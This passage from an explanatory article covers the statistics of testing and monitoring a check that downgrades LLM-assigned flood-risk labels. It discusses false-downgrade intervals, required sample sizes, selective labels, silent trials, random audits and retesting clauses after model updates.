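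Miller found a large effect of this sort in a reading test with many questions about each passage. Once he accounted for the grouping, the uncertainty in a model's average score was three times as large, and offsetting that would take about nine times as many questions. For flood data, the engineers could group cells by watershed and resample whole watersheds instead of single cells. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software for this kind of resampling and for McNemar's test, although it uses the overcautious versions of that test.

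### How many false downgrades are too many?

Of the 92 labels that the check lowered for GPT-4.1, six (6.5%) were false downgrades. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true shares that fit this result reasonably well. The commonly used Wilson interval is 3.0% to 13.5%. The exact method that *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes gives a slightly wider range, 2.4% to 13.7%.

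If a false downgrade does ten times as much harm as a justified one does good, the check breaks even when one downgrade in 11, or 9.1%, is false. The observed share is below that limit, but its interval includes it, so the experiment can't settle whether the check is worthwhile at that ratio. GPT-4.1's break-even ratio of harm to good is about 14, but it could be anywhere from 6 to 32. This calculation also counts the 70 partial corrections as full ones.

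To get a firmer answer, the city needs more downgrades with known outcomes. If the true share were exactly 9.1%, the share in a sample of n downgrades would vary around that value with a standard deviation of √(0.0909 × 0.9091 ÷ n). To rule out 9.1% at the usual 5% level, the observed share must be at least 1.645 standard deviations lower. If it is again 6.5%, the gap is 0.0257, and the required sample is:

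n = 1.645² × 0.0909 × 0.9091 ÷ 0.0257² ≈ 340

Even if the true share is 6.5%, a sample of 340 would succeed only about half the time, because the observed share is as likely to fall above 6.5% as below it. For an 80% chance of success, the city needs about 700 downgrades. At GPT-4.1's trigger rate, that means running the check on about 35,000 cells, more than seven times as many as in the flood test. About 5,100 of those cells would be severely damaged.

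The city can run the rule on all 35,000 places without knowing their true levels, so inspectors need to visit only the 700 or so where it fires.

The number of test cases required depends heavily on how close the rule's true error rate is to the limit. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculated how many cases it takes to have an 80% chance of showing that an error rate is below 10%. If the true rate is 5%, 179 cases are enough. Showing this for 50 groups at once, such as 50 districts, takes 450 cases per group. If the true rate is 9%, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407 cases. A rule that is only slightly better than the limit may therefore be impossible to approve with confidence, and it would save little anyway.

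### When the test finds no false downgrades

If a test finds no false downgrades among n downgrades, the true share of downgrades that are false could still plausibly be as high as 3/n, a bound known as the rule of three. If the true share is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n.

With a cost ratio of 10, the city would need about 33 downgrades in a row without a false one. With a ratio of 100, only 1% of downgrades can be false, so the city would need about 300 in a row. The same arithmetic works for recall. To show that a rule lowers fewer than 1% of correctly labeled severe cases, the engineers need about 300 such cases with none downgraded. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which showing that a program fails less than once in a billion runs takes three billion runs without a failure.

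A test can't show how a clause behaves if the clause never fires. The medium-to-low clause didn't change any of GPT-4.1's labels, so a city that had tested the check only with that model would have had no evidence about that clause.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Once the check is live, inspectors may never visit the streets whose risk labels it lowered, so the city's records no longer provide a fair test of the check.

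Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and a closely related problem in medical testing is called verification bias. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, encountered it at a company that gave small loans. When a model and the staff disagreed about a loan, the repayment record showed who was right only if the staff had approved it, because a refused loan had no repayment record.

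*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes how this can become a loop. The current model's score determines which outcomes the organisation observes, and the organisation uses those outcomes to judge the next model. A city that tuned its rule only on inspected streets would have the same problem.

Complaints are a poor way to estimate how many downgrades are wrong. Suppose the rule lowers the risk labels of 100 streets, residents of 20 of them complain, and inspectors find that eight of those 20 are truly high risk. The number of false downgrades among all 100 could be anything from eight to 88. The 40% rate among the inspected streets is probably higher than the rate among the other 80, because people are more likely to complain when the damage is bad.

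Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) show in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* how far such a selection can mislead. Using heart tracings from patients whose doctors had ordered an invasive heart test, they trained three models to predict who would then need a stent or bypass surgery. The models scored between 0.74 and 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Among untested patients, the same models scored between 0.38 and 0.48, worse than chance, at predicting serious heart events over the next 30 days. Untested patients have no test results, so the study had to use a different outcome for them, and the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

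Schubert and colleagues explain the reversal by how doctors choose patients for the test. Patients with a normal-looking tracing usually get the test only if something else is worrying, such as symptoms or a blood result. Normal tracings are therefore associated with disease in the tested group, and a model can learn that pattern even though it doesn't hold for everyone else. Likewise, a team that studied only the streets whose labels were lowered and that had complaints might conclude that high ground floors indicate severe damage.

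### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the rule runs on live cases and the software records the changes the rule would have made, but staff don't see them and the original labels stay in force. Inspectors still visit every street labeled high, so the city learns the true level of each street that the rule would have lowered to medium. Testing the medium-to-low clause requires extra visits if inspectors don't normally go to medium streets.

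Such a trial can uncover faults that tests on past data miss. *The silent trial* describes a model that detects blocked kidneys in infants. The model scored 0.90 on earlier data but 0.50, no better than chance, on new patients. The developers found that the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had changed. After they corrected for these changes, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials.

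*DEPLOYR*, a paper on software for running models inside a hospital's record system, adds that a silent trial can reveal when a test on past data relied on information that isn't available until later. In a new flood, for example, the trial would show on the first day that the neighbouring cells have no damage labels yet.

The main drawback of a silent trial is the time it takes. If a service sorts 1,000 cases a week and the rule fires on 2% of them, collecting 700 proposed downgrades takes 35 weeks, and the check saves no work in the meantime. The team also has to set its own standard for passing, preferably in advance. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals oversee AI, cites a 2026 survey of silent trials in healthcare that found no formal guidance for them. A silent trial also can't show how people will treat a lowered label, for example whether inspectors will still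 get to streets labeled medium within the week.

### Random audits after launch

Once the check is live, the city can keep learning about the check's mistakes by inspecting a random sample of the streets whose labels it would lower. The software could leave one in ten of those labels at high without telling the inspectors which ones. The inspectors would then visit those streets as quickly as any other street labeled high, before repairs hide the damage.

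Suppose the rule downgrades 1,000 streets a year, and six of the 100 audited streets are actually high risk. That suggests about 60 high-risk streets among the 1,000, with a plausible range of 28 to 125. This estimate is valid only because the city chose the 100 at random. The audit uses about a tenth of the inspections the check was supposed to save, and it protects only the sampled streets. If mistakes on some streets would do far more harm, such as a street with a nursing home, the city can audit those streets more often and adjust the estimate accordingly.

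Another option is to use the check only in randomly chosen districts. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that uses such a trial to compare two ways of making decisions when some outcomes are unseen. If inspectors find 60 severely damaged streets per 1,000 without the check and 55 with it, the check probably hid about five, although the trial can't show which ones. But with only 1,000 streets in each group, a difference of five could easily be chance. An audit gives a clearer answer for the same effort because every visit goes to a street where the rule fired.

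Sometimes even an inspection can't establish the right label. If a doctor treats a patient early, nobody learns what would have happened without the early treatment. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) addresses this problem in predicting neurological recovery by having experts estimate the missing outcomes. It evaluates these cases separately from those with known outcomes, which is sensible because the experts may be wrong.

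### Retest every clause when the model changes

A test result applies only to the model that produced the labels, so a city that replaced GPT-4.1 with DeepSeek-R1 would have to test both clauses again.

This also applies to switching to a newer version of the same model, because newer versions aren't reliably better at assigning labels. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared successive versions of several models, using the same instructions to grade search results from 0 to 3. On one test set, agreement with human graders fell from 55.8% for GPT-4o Mini to 35.6% for GPT-5 Mini. With a different set of instructions, it rose from 39.0% to 45.1%. The update from Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite improved overall agreement, but it also turned 5.7% of the older version's correct grades into wrong ones.

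After an update, the team should rerun the whole set of past cases, because the cases that the update is likely to break are hard to identify. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tried several warning signs, such as low confidence, on six updates of small models, and none worked best for every task and update. Rerunning the whole set takes little work once the true levels are on record.

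Providers also update models without changing their names, as Kaplan points out, so the team can't always wait for an announcement. It can rerun the saved cases every month and compare the number of changed labels with the variation in the null test. If more labels change than that variation would explain, the team should suspend the check and keep the model's labels until it has retested each clause. It also needs some new cases each time, because a rule repeatedly adjusted to the same cases will look better on them than it really is.
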